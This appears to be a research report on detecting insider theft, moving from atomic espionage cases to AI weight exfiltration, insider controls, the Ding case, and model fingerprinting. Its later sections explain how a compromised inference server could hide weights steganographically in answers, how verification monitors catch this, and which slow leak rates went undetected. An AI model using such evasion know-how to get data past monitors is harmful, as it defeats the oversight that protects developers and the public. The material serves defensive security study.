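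Philby arrived in Washington in October 1949 as liaison officer for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and regularly received summaries of the translations. He had already warned Moscow about Gouzenko's defection in 1945. A decrypted reply from Moscow, dated 17 September, twelve days after the defection, confirms his report. His warning may be why British surveillance of Nunn May never caught a Soviet contact.

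Moscow could not undo the damage once it knew about Venona, because the Americans already had the wartime telegrams and could keep working on them. But Moscow could change its current ciphers, and in 1948 the Americans lost access to several important Soviet systems. Benson and many of his colleagues blamed Weisband for the loss, although a US Navy study that October had found no clear evidence of a leak. Moscow could also warn agents whom the analysts were about to identify. In Benson's view, Philby came too late to save Fuchs. But Philby followed the search for HOMER, the covername of the British diplomat Donald Maclean, and tipped Maclean off in time for him to flee in May 1951.

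Weisband's exposure followed the same pattern as the atomic spies'. Two people at Arlington Hall had privately reported doubts about his loyalty, probably in 1949, and officials restricted some of his access. But an Army background investigation a few months later, which included interviews with two of his friends, found nothing against him. He was exposed through a chain of associates that began in the cables. Analysts found a courier named Amadeo Sabatini in the decrypted messages, and Sabatini told the FBI about Jones York, an aircraft engineer in California who had sold secrets to the KGB. In April 1950 York described an earlier contact, "Bill", who had introduced himself in 1941 with half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. York picked out Weisband's picture as Bill's. Weisband denied everything. He was never tried for espionage, but a court sent him to prison for a year for contempt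 after he failed to follow a grand jury's instructions.

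## Did rivals' nuclear weapons reveal the thefts behind them?

A country that steals a bomb design will usually want to test the bomb, and in the 1940s a test threw radioactive dust into the air, where other countries could collect it. The United States might therefore learn of a theft by examining the thief's weapon, as well as from cables, defectors and informants. American analysts did this after the first Soviet test in 1949, and they tried something similar in the 1990s, when Chinese tests led them to suspect a theft from Los Alamos.

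### Alert 112

In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the Air Force to detect foreign nuclear explosions. Weather planes on routes around Alaska and Japan carried paper filters that trapped dust, and technicians checked the filters for radioactivity after each flight. The system had produced 111 alerts by the end of August 1949, all from natural causes, according to Burr (2009).

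The Soviet Union exploded its bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August. Five days later, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back two filters with radioactivity readings of 85 and 153 counts per minute. The Air Force had recently lowered its alert level to 50. Its crews didn't know what they were looking for. Over the next two weeks, they flew 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, according to Northrup and Rock, two officials of the detection programme.

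Radioactive dust could also have come from a reactor accident, so chemists had to establish when the material had formed. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces a mixture of isotopes that decay at different, known rates. Molybdenum-99 loses half its activity every 2.75 days, while cerium-144 takes about 285 days. Eleven days after an explosion, the molybdenum is down to a sixteenth of its original activity and the cerium has lost less than 3 percent. A chemist who knows the starting ratio of the two can calculate the age of a sample:

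age = ln(starting ratio ÷ measured ratio) ÷ (decay rate of molybdenum − decay rate of cerium)

Pairs of isotopes can date a nuclear event because each isotope decays at a known rate. Every pair should give the same date for a bomb, which forms all the isotopes at once, but the dates disagree for a reactor, where the isotopes build up over weeks or months. Tracerlab, the Air Force's contractor, calculated a time within an hour of the actual explosion, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. The Air Force's own report gave a more cautious estimate of between 27 and 30 August.

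The Navy reached the same conclusion from rainwater. Its scientists collected rain from a clean aluminium roof on Kodiak Island, Alaska, and used aluminium sulphate to make the suspended particles settle out. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, describes samples so radioactive that the Navy's chemists did not want to stop working on them to analyse an Air Force filter.

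The Soviet bomb was far easier to discover than the theft behind it. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. The Soviet government had said nothing about the test and did not know that the United States could detect one. The public did not learn of Fuchs's spying until the following year.

### A surprise that proved little

The Soviet test came much earlier than American intelligence had expected. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's forecasts and one its predecessor issued in 1946.

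| Forecast issued | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The last of these forecasts came out five days before the test. Analysts repeated their most likely date, mid-1953, on 20 September, after the Air Force had concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress that the forecast had been wrong by only a few months. That is roughly true of the earliest date in the forecast, but the most likely date was wrong by nearly four years.

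Those four years are weak evidence of spying, because the forecast's most important assumption was wrong. Analysts had relied on prewar geological surveys to conclude that the Soviet Union had very little usable uranium, but the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals by 1946.

The CIA had evidence that the assumption was wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that 30 tons of calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they decided that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore for such a programme, and kept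 their forecast.

Better use of the Bitterfeld reports would therefore have made the test less surprising, even if nobody had known about Fuchs. A company may likewise be surprised by how soon a rival produces a better AI model. Before suspecting theft, it would need to know whether it had underestimated the rival's computers or engineers.

### What the debris could show

The Air Force concluded that the Soviet device was a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, a heavy shell around the core. The bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki also had a plutonium core and a uranium tamper. The Navy separated a tiny amount of plutonium from its Kodiak samples, and the finding stayed top secret for more than a dozen years. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission mentioned it in an after-dinner speech in October 1949, but apparently none of the reporters present noticed.

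The debris by itself could not have proved that the Soviet Union had stolen the design, though *Invention & Technology* treats the similarity to the Nagasaki bomb as proof of spying on a massive scale. The Soviet bomb was indeed a copy, and according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the atomic spies can teach about AI, Soviet intelligence had received the American design from two separate spies.

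Much of the resemblance followed from physics and geology. The Soviet Union had mostly low-grade ore, which made plutonium cheaper and quicker to produce than enough separated uranium-235. A plutonium bomb has to use implosion, because the simpler method of firing one piece of material into another doesn't work with plutonium. A competent team with no spies might have arrived at a plutonium core inside a uranium shell. It would also have had the Smyth Report, the official account of the Manhattan Project that the US government published in August 1945. Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide.

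Fallout is also an imperfect record of a bomb's contents. Different elements end up in different particles in the fireball, so a sample's composition doesn't directly match the device's (Bonamici, 2018, *Volatility in the Trinity Fireball as Recorded in Glassy Fallout Debris*). Even so, after a Soviet test in August 1953, American physicists worked out from the debris that the bomb had alternating layers of uranium and a hydrogen fuel, compressed by ordinary explosives. Hans Bethe, one of those physicists, compared it to the Alarm Clock, an American design that Edward Teller had proposed in 1946. Teller had thought of it after Fuchs left Los Alamos, and historians generally credit the Soviet version to Andrei Sakharov. Two designs can therefore closely resemble each other without a theft.

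Some American politicians suspected outside help in 1949. At a closed hearing on 17 October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets would have found the best method "without a little assistance from some place or the other". Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, praised Soviet science in reply. He may not have known of the theft, because the CIA received its first Venona translations only in 1953, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996).

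The test may have made the investigation more urgent, but it did not lead the codebreakers and the FBI to Fuchs. Benson dates his identification to four days before the test and nine days before the first radioactive filter. AFSA (1950), a memo from the Armed Forces Security Agency, which had taken over the codebreaking, also gives August. Even if Dombey's later date is right, the codebreakers had begun work on the relevant cables long before anyone found fallout.

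### Learning from a rival's fallout

The hydrogen bomb makes it even harder to infer theft from a rival's weapon, because a country could learn from that weapon without having a spy. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, and many people assumed that he had told Moscow how to build one. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, used a declassified history by Bethe to argue that he could not have. The design he knew about was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, that an atomic bomb would heat until it ignited. American calculations in 1950 showed that this design would probably never work.

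In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with a design that did work. It used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before igniting it. Bethe thought the Americans had found it through a series of accidents, and wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project took a similar course. In November 1955 the Soviet Union successfully tested a bomb that worked on the same principle.

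Bethe's explanation was that Soviet scientists had learned from the fallout of the first American test of the new design, in November 1952. The debris contained isotopes that form only when the fuel is under enormous compression, so scientists who analysed it could have worked out the most important idea. Hirsch and Mathews could not show that the Soviets did, but they reported that British scientists had learned the idea this way, from debris that the American government gave them from the 1955 Soviet test. Invention & Technology instead credits Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich with discovering the idea for themselves in 1954.

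The American and Soviet hydrogen bombs were strikingly similar, but it would have been wrong to blame the obvious suspect, a convicted spy who had attended the relevant conference. A country can learn about a rival's bomb by studying its fallout. In a close equivalent, an AI company can train its own model on the answers that a rival's model gives to the public. The two models may then resemble each other even though nobody has copied a file.

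### The W-88

The W-88, the warhead of the American submarine-launched Trident II missile, is small for its explosive power. Between 1992 and 1996 China tested smaller and more modern warheads than it had before, and in 1995 several weapons scientists at Los Alamos began to suspect that stolen American designs had helped. They had less evidence than the analysts of 1949. China tested underground, so they had no fallout cloud to sample, and seismic records show the size of an explosion but little about the shape of the device.

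The suspicion became much stronger when a man approached the CIA outside China that year and handed over a Chinese government document dated 1988. It contained secret design information about the W-88 and details of other American warheads. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him. Why China would reveal what it knew is still unclear. But American analysts judged the information genuine, and if the date is also genuine, China had obtained it at least seven years before the United States found out.

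Official reviews agreed that China had obtained secrets but disagreed about how it had used them. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The intelligence agencies' damage assessment, released that April, agreed that espionage had probably accelerated the Chinese programme, but judged that Chinese designers had more likely used American information in their own work than copied an American warhead. The designers had also learned from conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and their own research, and the assessment concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined".

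This seems the more careful reading. The Chinese tests showed that China could build small warheads, and the document showed that it had some American information. Neither showed how much the information had helped or where China got it.

### The choice of a suspect

The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, nevertheless looked for the thief at Los Alamos. Its investigators concentrated on people who had known about the W-88 and had travelled to China. In May 1996 they gave the FBI the names of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American engineer at the laboratory, and his wife, Sylvia. Lee worked on the computer programs that designers used to model warheads. He had also come to the FBI's attention in 1982, when he telephoned a scientist it suspected of passing secrets to China.

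Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, reviewed the case for the attorney general and delivered a highly critical report in 2000. The scientists who assessed the Chinese programme had been more divided than the Energy Department led the FBI to believe, and they had not established that the leak came from Los Alamos. The FBI accepted the department's account without questioning it enough, then spent years investigating Lee when it should have been asking who else could have supplied the information.

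Many people could have given China the W-88 information, because descriptions of the warhead had gone to hundreds of addresses in the armed forces, other government agencies and the companies that worked on the missile. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that investigators had picked out Lee largely because of his Chinese ancestry, which the Energy Department's intelligence chief denied. The FBI widened its search in September 1999, but prosecutors have never charged anyone with giving the information to China. This report therefore classes the case as discovered but not attributed.

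### Lee's tapes

The FBI did not examine Lee's computer files until March 1999, nearly three years after it began investigating him. Officials had believed they needed a court's permission, although a form Lee signed in 1995 might have allowed a search without it. In the files, agents found something that had not been part of the inquiry.

In 1993 and 1994, Lee moved large collections of files from the laboratory's classified network to an unclassified one and copied most of them onto nine portable tapes. He made a tenth tape in 1997, while the FBI was already investigating him. The files included programs that simulate nuclear explosions, the data those programs need, and descriptions of particular warheads. The Chinese document was dated five years before the copying began, so the copied files could not have been its source.

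On 10 December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts. In 39 of them, under the Atomic Energy Act, it charged him with removing or acquiring restricted nuclear data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country. In the other 20 it charged him with unlawfully gathering or keeping national defence information. It did not charge him with giving anything to China or anyone else.

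Lee spent 278 days in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement, while the case against him weakened. Government witnesses had said the files could alter the world's strategic balance. But John Richter, a weapons designer who had helped raise the original alarm about the W-88, testified that about 99 percent of the information was already public. An FBI agent also admitted that some of his earlier testimony about Lee's supposed deceptions was wrong.

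On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. He admitted that in 1994 he had used an unsecured computer to download such information onto a tape, and that he had kept the tape knowing he was not authorised to have it outside his division. He did not admit intending to harm the United States, and he denied passing the tapes to anyone. The judge, James Parker, sentenced him to time served and apologised to him for the conditions of his detention. Lee said he had thrown away the missing tapes, and the FBI never found them.

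These tapes are the closest nuclear precedent for an employee copying the file that holds an AI model. Agents discovered the copying about six years after it began and about two years after Lee made the tenth tape. They knew immediately who had made the copies because they were already searching Lee's files. Investigators never established that he had made them for anybody, and he said they were backups.

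Such copying could probably stay hidden for longer than six years. Agents found the transfers only because they were investigating Lee for a different leak, without good evidence that he was responsible for it. If the Energy Department had settled on another suspect, agents might never have found the copying.

The laboratory's computers had held the evidence from the start, and investigators used those records years later to reconstruct which files Lee had moved and when. A Los Alamos computer specialist told a Senate subcommittee that the laboratory's automatic monitoring would have flagged transfers that large, but nobody appears to have followed up any warning. The files came to about 800 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model.

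## Would an AI company notice an insider copying its weights?

An AI company's own computers can record an employee copying files, an advantage Los Alamos also had in the 1990s. Lee's tapes show that such records do little good if nobody follows up on them. Companies can also require approval by a second person and limit outbound transfers. Logging, approval and transfer limits can reveal a theft at different times.

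### Before, during and after the copying

Requiring a second person's approval can reveal an attempted theft before any data has moved. The system blocks sensitive actions, such as copying the weights to a new place, until a colleague approves them. The colleague sees who is asking and can find out why. This probably helps more when requests are rare, because someone who gets thirty a day may approve most of them at a glance. The control also doesn't track what happens to a copy after a colleague has approved it for a good reason.

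An outbound transfer limit works while the theft is under way. It caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time, which sets a minimum for how long a full copy takes:

minimum time = file size ÷ amount allowed out per day

Suppose a company limits outgoing data to at most 1 percent of the size of its weights file each day. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a day, so a full copy takes at least 100 days. Without the limit, it would take less than a quarter of an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The limit blocks any faster transfer, and the blocked attempt can set off an alarm. An insider who stays below the limit gives the company more than three months to notice.

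Those months help the company only if someone is looking for the transfers. If the company has the same chance *p* of noticing them each day, independently of other days, its chance of noticing before a 100-day copy is complete is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

| Chance of noticing on any one day | Copy takes 1 day | Copy takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 3% | 3% | 95% |
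| 5% | 5% | 99% |

On these assumptions, even poor monitoring is quite likely to detect the copying over 100 days. But the days are not independent. If an engineer has set up an alert wrongly, or nobody reads its messages, the alert will fail on the hundredth day for the same reason as on the first.

Faults of this kind can last longer than 100 days. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a gap in the classifier programs meant to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The gap had lasted eleven months without the company noticing, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document. Those classifiers don't protect the weights, but the company missed the gap even though it was publishing formal assessments of its risks at the time.

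Access records can reveal a theft soon after it happens or years later. They list which account opened or copied which file, when, and from which machine. An automatic rule can turn an odd entry into an alert within minutes, but an entry that triggers no rule stays in storage until somebody has a reason to look for it. Because the records usually identify an account, and therefore a person, a company that finds a theft may learn who did it the same day, although the records will seldom show whom the employee was working for. In the Venona cases, by contrast, the codebreakers could know about a theft for months or years before they identified the spy.

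A transfer limit does not cover every insider. Some employees have to send the weights to other data centres for their jobs, so the company has to exempt those transfers or approve them separately. Others administer the limit, or work with the machines and drives and could carry data out of the building without using the network. To guard against theft by these employees, the company depends on approvals, access records and physical security.

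The limit also does almost nothing to prevent the theft of know-how. All the files on Lee's tapes would have used less than a tenth of the example's daily allowance.

### What companies say they have in place

When Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, it described its controls, which included limits on outbound bandwidth, approval by two people, control over the software on employees' computers, and a formal process for changing its systems. The company aimed these measures at attackers other than states, and said its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". A lower bandwidth limit gives the company more time to notice a theft. Copying out the whole model would take 100 days at a limit of 1 percent of the model per day, but only two days at 50 percent.

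Anthropic's policy at the time committed the company to robust controls against basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. Sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, matter most here, but the policy declared them outside that commitment, along with insiders whom a state had compromised. The company might still catch a sophisticated insider, since some of the same controls apply to everyone, but it did not claim that it would.

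Prosecutors had to show that Google took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, so they have described its controls in some detail. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Google engineer Linwei Ding describes a system that monitored and logged certain transfers to and from the company's network. Google also logged employees' uploads to file-sharing services and limited access to the most sensitive documents to staff whose work involved them. It combined badge records, login addresses and other data to look for suspicious patterns. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

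On paper this is a thorough set of controls. It was in place while Ding copied more than a thousand files.

### How Google found out about Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. He was authorised to see confidential information about their chips, machines and software. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading this information to a personal account, and he continued until 2 May 2023. The Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, gives April as the end date.

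The files he took described Google's own AI chips, the systems built around chips from other companies, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a specialised network card. They did not include model weights. A company would have had to build a supercomputer before it could use the documents, and an expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system from them.

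Google's monitoring did catch Ding once. On about 2 December 2023, while he was in China, he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days, and on 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that Ding was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. Ding denied having another job. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential material, and Fuller closed the case.

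Fuller's inquiry apparently did not check Ding's earlier uploads. The company had the records, and it found the main theft when it searched them three weeks later. In those three weeks, Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would put the download in the same period. Security officials had made a similar mistake with Seborer in 1949.

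Google discovered the main theft after somebody outside the company told it, on about 29 December 2023, that Ding had presented himself as the head of a Chinese start-up. He had done so on 24 November at an investor conference in Beijing, where he boasted in one of his slides of his work on Google's computing platform. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the tip. Google suspended Ding's access about an hour after receiving the tip, then searched his network history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023.

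Detection therefore came about 19 months after the first upload and nearly eight months after the last upload of the main series. Attribution took almost no extra time. Google passed the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched Ding's house the next day, one day before his flight out of the United States. They arrested him on 6 March, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested*. Koval and Seborer, by contrast, had left the country several years before the FBI began looking for them.

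The known size of the theft grew even after it was discovered. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in the first charges in March 2024, more than 1,000 in the second indictment in February 2025, and over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages by the trial. They offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anybody, and his lawyers described them as personal notes. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, but in June the judge had yet to rule on part of the espionage charges, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

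### Why nobody saw the uploads

At the trial, Google's security staff gave the volume of data as part of the explanation. One system recorded about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and another recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If that rate also held during Ding's main uploads, his thousand or so files were among roughly two billion uploads and downloads, or about one in every two million.

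With numbers like these, even a very accurate alarm produces mostly false alerts. A rule that wrongly flags only one innocent event in 10,000 would still produce 600 false alerts a day, and a team that had to review them all would have little time for each upload. A company can change the rule to flag fewer events, but it will then miss more thefts.

However, volume does not explain everything. In December 2023 a colleague was scanning Ding's badge at his California office while Ding's laptop was connecting from China. The Impossible Location Signal was designed to detect this mismatch, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official who studies Chinese economic espionage, called the case "a big failure on the part of Google security".

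A copied weight file should be easier to notice than Ding's documents. Thousands of engineers upload documents every day, but far fewer people have a reason to move a terabyte out of the systems that hold a frontier model. A company might see only a few such transfers a day and could have somebody check each one. But the people with a legitimate reason to make these transfers are the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic's standard put out of scope. A large transfer by one of them is less suspicious, because moving large files is their job.

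A similar theft might also be discovered sooner today than Ding's was. Human analysts could not read six million events a day in 2022, but an AI system could now at least sort through them and compare each one with the employee's usual work. It would still produce false alarms, and someone would still have to decide how to respond to its alerts, which is the step Google got wrong on 8 December.

### Servers that have to send data out

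A limit of 10 gigabytes a day might suit a storage system that rarely needs to send anything outside, but it cannot work for the servers that run a popular model, because they send answers to customers all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the example of a one-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day. An attacker who controlled the servers and could use all of that traffic could copy out the whole model in about a day.

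In this research, the attacker has taken over a server that answers customers and hides pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography. The defence checks the servers' answers, so it would not detect an employee who copied the weights from storage. It could help against an insider only if that person stole the weights by tampering with a server.

The defence depends on the way a language model produces text. At each step the model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The server then picks one with the help of random numbers. A computer generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. In one common method, the right choice is the token *i* with the largest value of

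score(*i*) ÷ temperature + random number(*i*)

where the temperature is a setting that controls how much the text varies. The company can repeat the calculation on a machine it trusts and compare the result with what the server sent. If the tokens differ, the server may have chosen a different one in order to carry hidden data.

The server may also have done nothing wrong. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and when two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. In tests on four openly available models, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found such mismatches in 0.4 to 1.75 percent of the tokens that honest servers produced. Between 41 and 87 percent of complete answers contained at least one, so an alarm triggered by every mismatch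 would constantly flag honest servers.

Rinberg and colleagues deal with this by estimating how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token, then calculating how much information an attacker could still hide among the plausible tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, they reduced the share of output an attacker could use to less than 0.5 percent, which would slow the attacker down at least 200-fold. In their example, the attacker could send at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing the terabyte would take over 200 days.

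They present the scheme as a step from the third to the fourth of RAND's five security levels. A system at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, while one at the fourth can probably stop most standard operations by the most capable cyber organisations. They also argue that if a leak takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

The paper is less clear about how often the scheme would accuse an honest server. It gives the false-positive rate as less than 0.01 in one place and as 0.01 percent, a hundred times lower, in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five false positives at the higher rate. At the lower rate, about one such answer in twenty would contain any.

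### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker might leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. The company can combine evidence from many answers, but testing repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If it runs a fresh test every day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues solve this with a running score, known in statistics as an e-process. For each answer, the monitor checks whether any mismatch is too large to blame comfortably on rounding, meaning that the token the server should have picked was clearly ahead of the next best. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor updates it:

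new score = old score × [1 + λ × (A − q)]

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a large mismatch and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ sets how strongly each answer counts, and the monitor chooses it using only earlier answers.

Suppose *q* is 10 percent and λ is 5. An answer with a large mismatch then multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. The average multiplier on honest traffic is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, but it can grow quickly on suspicious traffic.

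| Answer | Large mismatch? | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | yes | 5.5 | 30.3 |
| 3 | no | 0.5 | 15.1 |
| 4 | yes | 5.5 | 83.2 |
| 5 | yes | 5.5 | 457.5 |

The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 200, which in this example happens at the fifth answer. None of the four mismatches proves anything, since one honest answer in ten contains one. But an honest server would produce at least four in five answers only about once in 2,200 tries. (The real monitor is slower at first, because it has to learn λ as it goes.)

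The guarantee comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler who plays a fair or unfavourable game and can never go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning one dollar into 200. When the server is honest, the score behaves like the gambler's money, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5 percent, even if the company checks it after every answer for years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for the possibility that they have underestimated *q*, which brings the total to 1 percent.

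They estimate *q* cautiously, using 125 answers from a server they trust. Even if none of the 125 contained a large mismatch, their formula would give a rate of about 5.6 percent. They also run seven versions of the score, each with a different definition of a large mismatch, and average them.

The guarantee holds only if honest traffic continues to resemble the traffic used to set up the monitor. This requires the model, the hardware and software, and the mix of questions to stay the same, which they probably would not do for long at a busy AI company. If engineers had to recalibrate the monitor every month, each new version would have up to a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and the chance of a false alarm within a year could be as high as 12 percent. That would still be tolerable, though higher than the 1 percent the theorem appears to guarantee.

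In tests against an attacker who did not know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each of the four models, usually after 6 to 14 answers. It never raised the alarm in an honest stream. For comparison, the researchers turned Rinberg and colleagues' earlier method into an alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. This alarm missed the attack completely and went off in every honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier paper had not specified how to combine evidence over time. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

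When the attacker could also reconstruct the seed, the monitor caught the leak reliably on two of the models at the higher leak rates tested, but hardly ever on the other two within 250 answers. The fastest leak that it never caught in those tests carried about 0.03 bits per token, on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, servers sending 1,000 gigabytes a day would need almost three years to send that many. A leak this slow is probably useless for stealing a frontier model, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that it could still carry a small secret, such as a password.

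### Other insider cases of 2026

The recorder that staff found at OpenAI after about two days was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's account. The accused engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, had worked on the company's product team since July 2025 and was not authorised to use the room. Prosecutors allege that he entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, identification and a similar device.

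OpenAI apparently identified a suspect within about a week of the installation. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used its own AI models to understand the device and work out which employee had planted it. OpenAI is describing its own product, and the bag would have been strong evidence without any AI. But the case suggests that a company can quickly identify the insider responsible once it has something to investigate.

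It is not clear that anyone took anything. At most, the recorder captured conversations about research and business plans, and OpenAI said it had no sign that weights, source code or customer data had been stolen. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the motion for release by Alfozan's lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that on 3 December Alfozan was free on a $1 million bond and prosecutors were asking a judge to return him to custody.

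A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, and used it for work outside their assignments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It says nobody took weights or reached its core networks.

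Two other cases involved hardware. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that an engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI in January still had access to Apple's network storage and downloaded dozens of files about unreleased products. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claims. According to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026), Apple discovered the fault that allowed this access while investigating internal messages, and the access had lasted for weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that in February prosecutors charged two former Google engineers and the husband of one of them with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's phones.

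| Case | What the insider took, or allegedly took | Time to discovery | How the owner found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, uploads of 2022–23 | over 1,000 files on chips and data-centre software | 19 months | outside tip |
| Ding, upload of December 2023 | 66 files | 6 days or less | internal monitoring |
| OpenAI recorder | conversations, if anything | about 2 days | staff found the device |
| Anthropic's contractors | use of models, not copies | several weeks | outside tip |
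| Former Apple engineer | dozens of hardware files | about 6 months at most | inquiry into internal messages |

None of these cases involved weights, and the table, like the one of atomic spies, leaves out undiscovered thefts. But it shows that a company with the same monitoring in place can notice one of an employee's uploads within a week and miss a series of others for a year and a half.

Google learned of the main theft, which had the longest lag in the table, because of what Ding did with his new company, much as the American government learned of most atomic spies from evidence on the Soviet side. Ding had advertised his experience at Google to a room full of investors, and somebody passed it on. If he had kept quiet about his work at Google or found his investors in private, he would probably have been in Beijing on 8 January 2024, and Google might still believe that he had taken 66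 files and deleted them.

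## Could an owner recognise its stolen model in public use?

An owner that misses the copying has another chance to detect it if the rival brings the stolen model to market. In 1949 American chemists had to infer the contents of the Soviet bomb from dust on a filter. An AI company can gather more evidence, because it can query a rival's public model as often as it likes, and some rivals publish their weights. Researchers have developed several methods, called model fingerprinting, for testing whether one model derives from another using the weights or the outputs.

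A thief probably wouldn't release the file unchanged. Companies routinely fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, to improve it at some task or change its manner. A good test has to recognise the stolen model after such changes without flagging other models that happen to behave like it. This is much easier if the rival publishes the weights than if it keeps them private and sells access.

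### If the rival publishes the weights

A model's weights start as random numbers. Training changes them but leaves traces of the starting values. Two companies that start from different random numbers will get different weights, even if they use the same architecture and data.

One trace is the order of the model's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, which respond to different patterns in the text. Their numbering is arbitrary, so there is no reason for unit 1 in one model to resemble unit 1 in a model that someone else trained from scratch. Fine-tuning usually changes each unit only a little, so unit 1 in a stolen model should still resemble unit 1 in the original.

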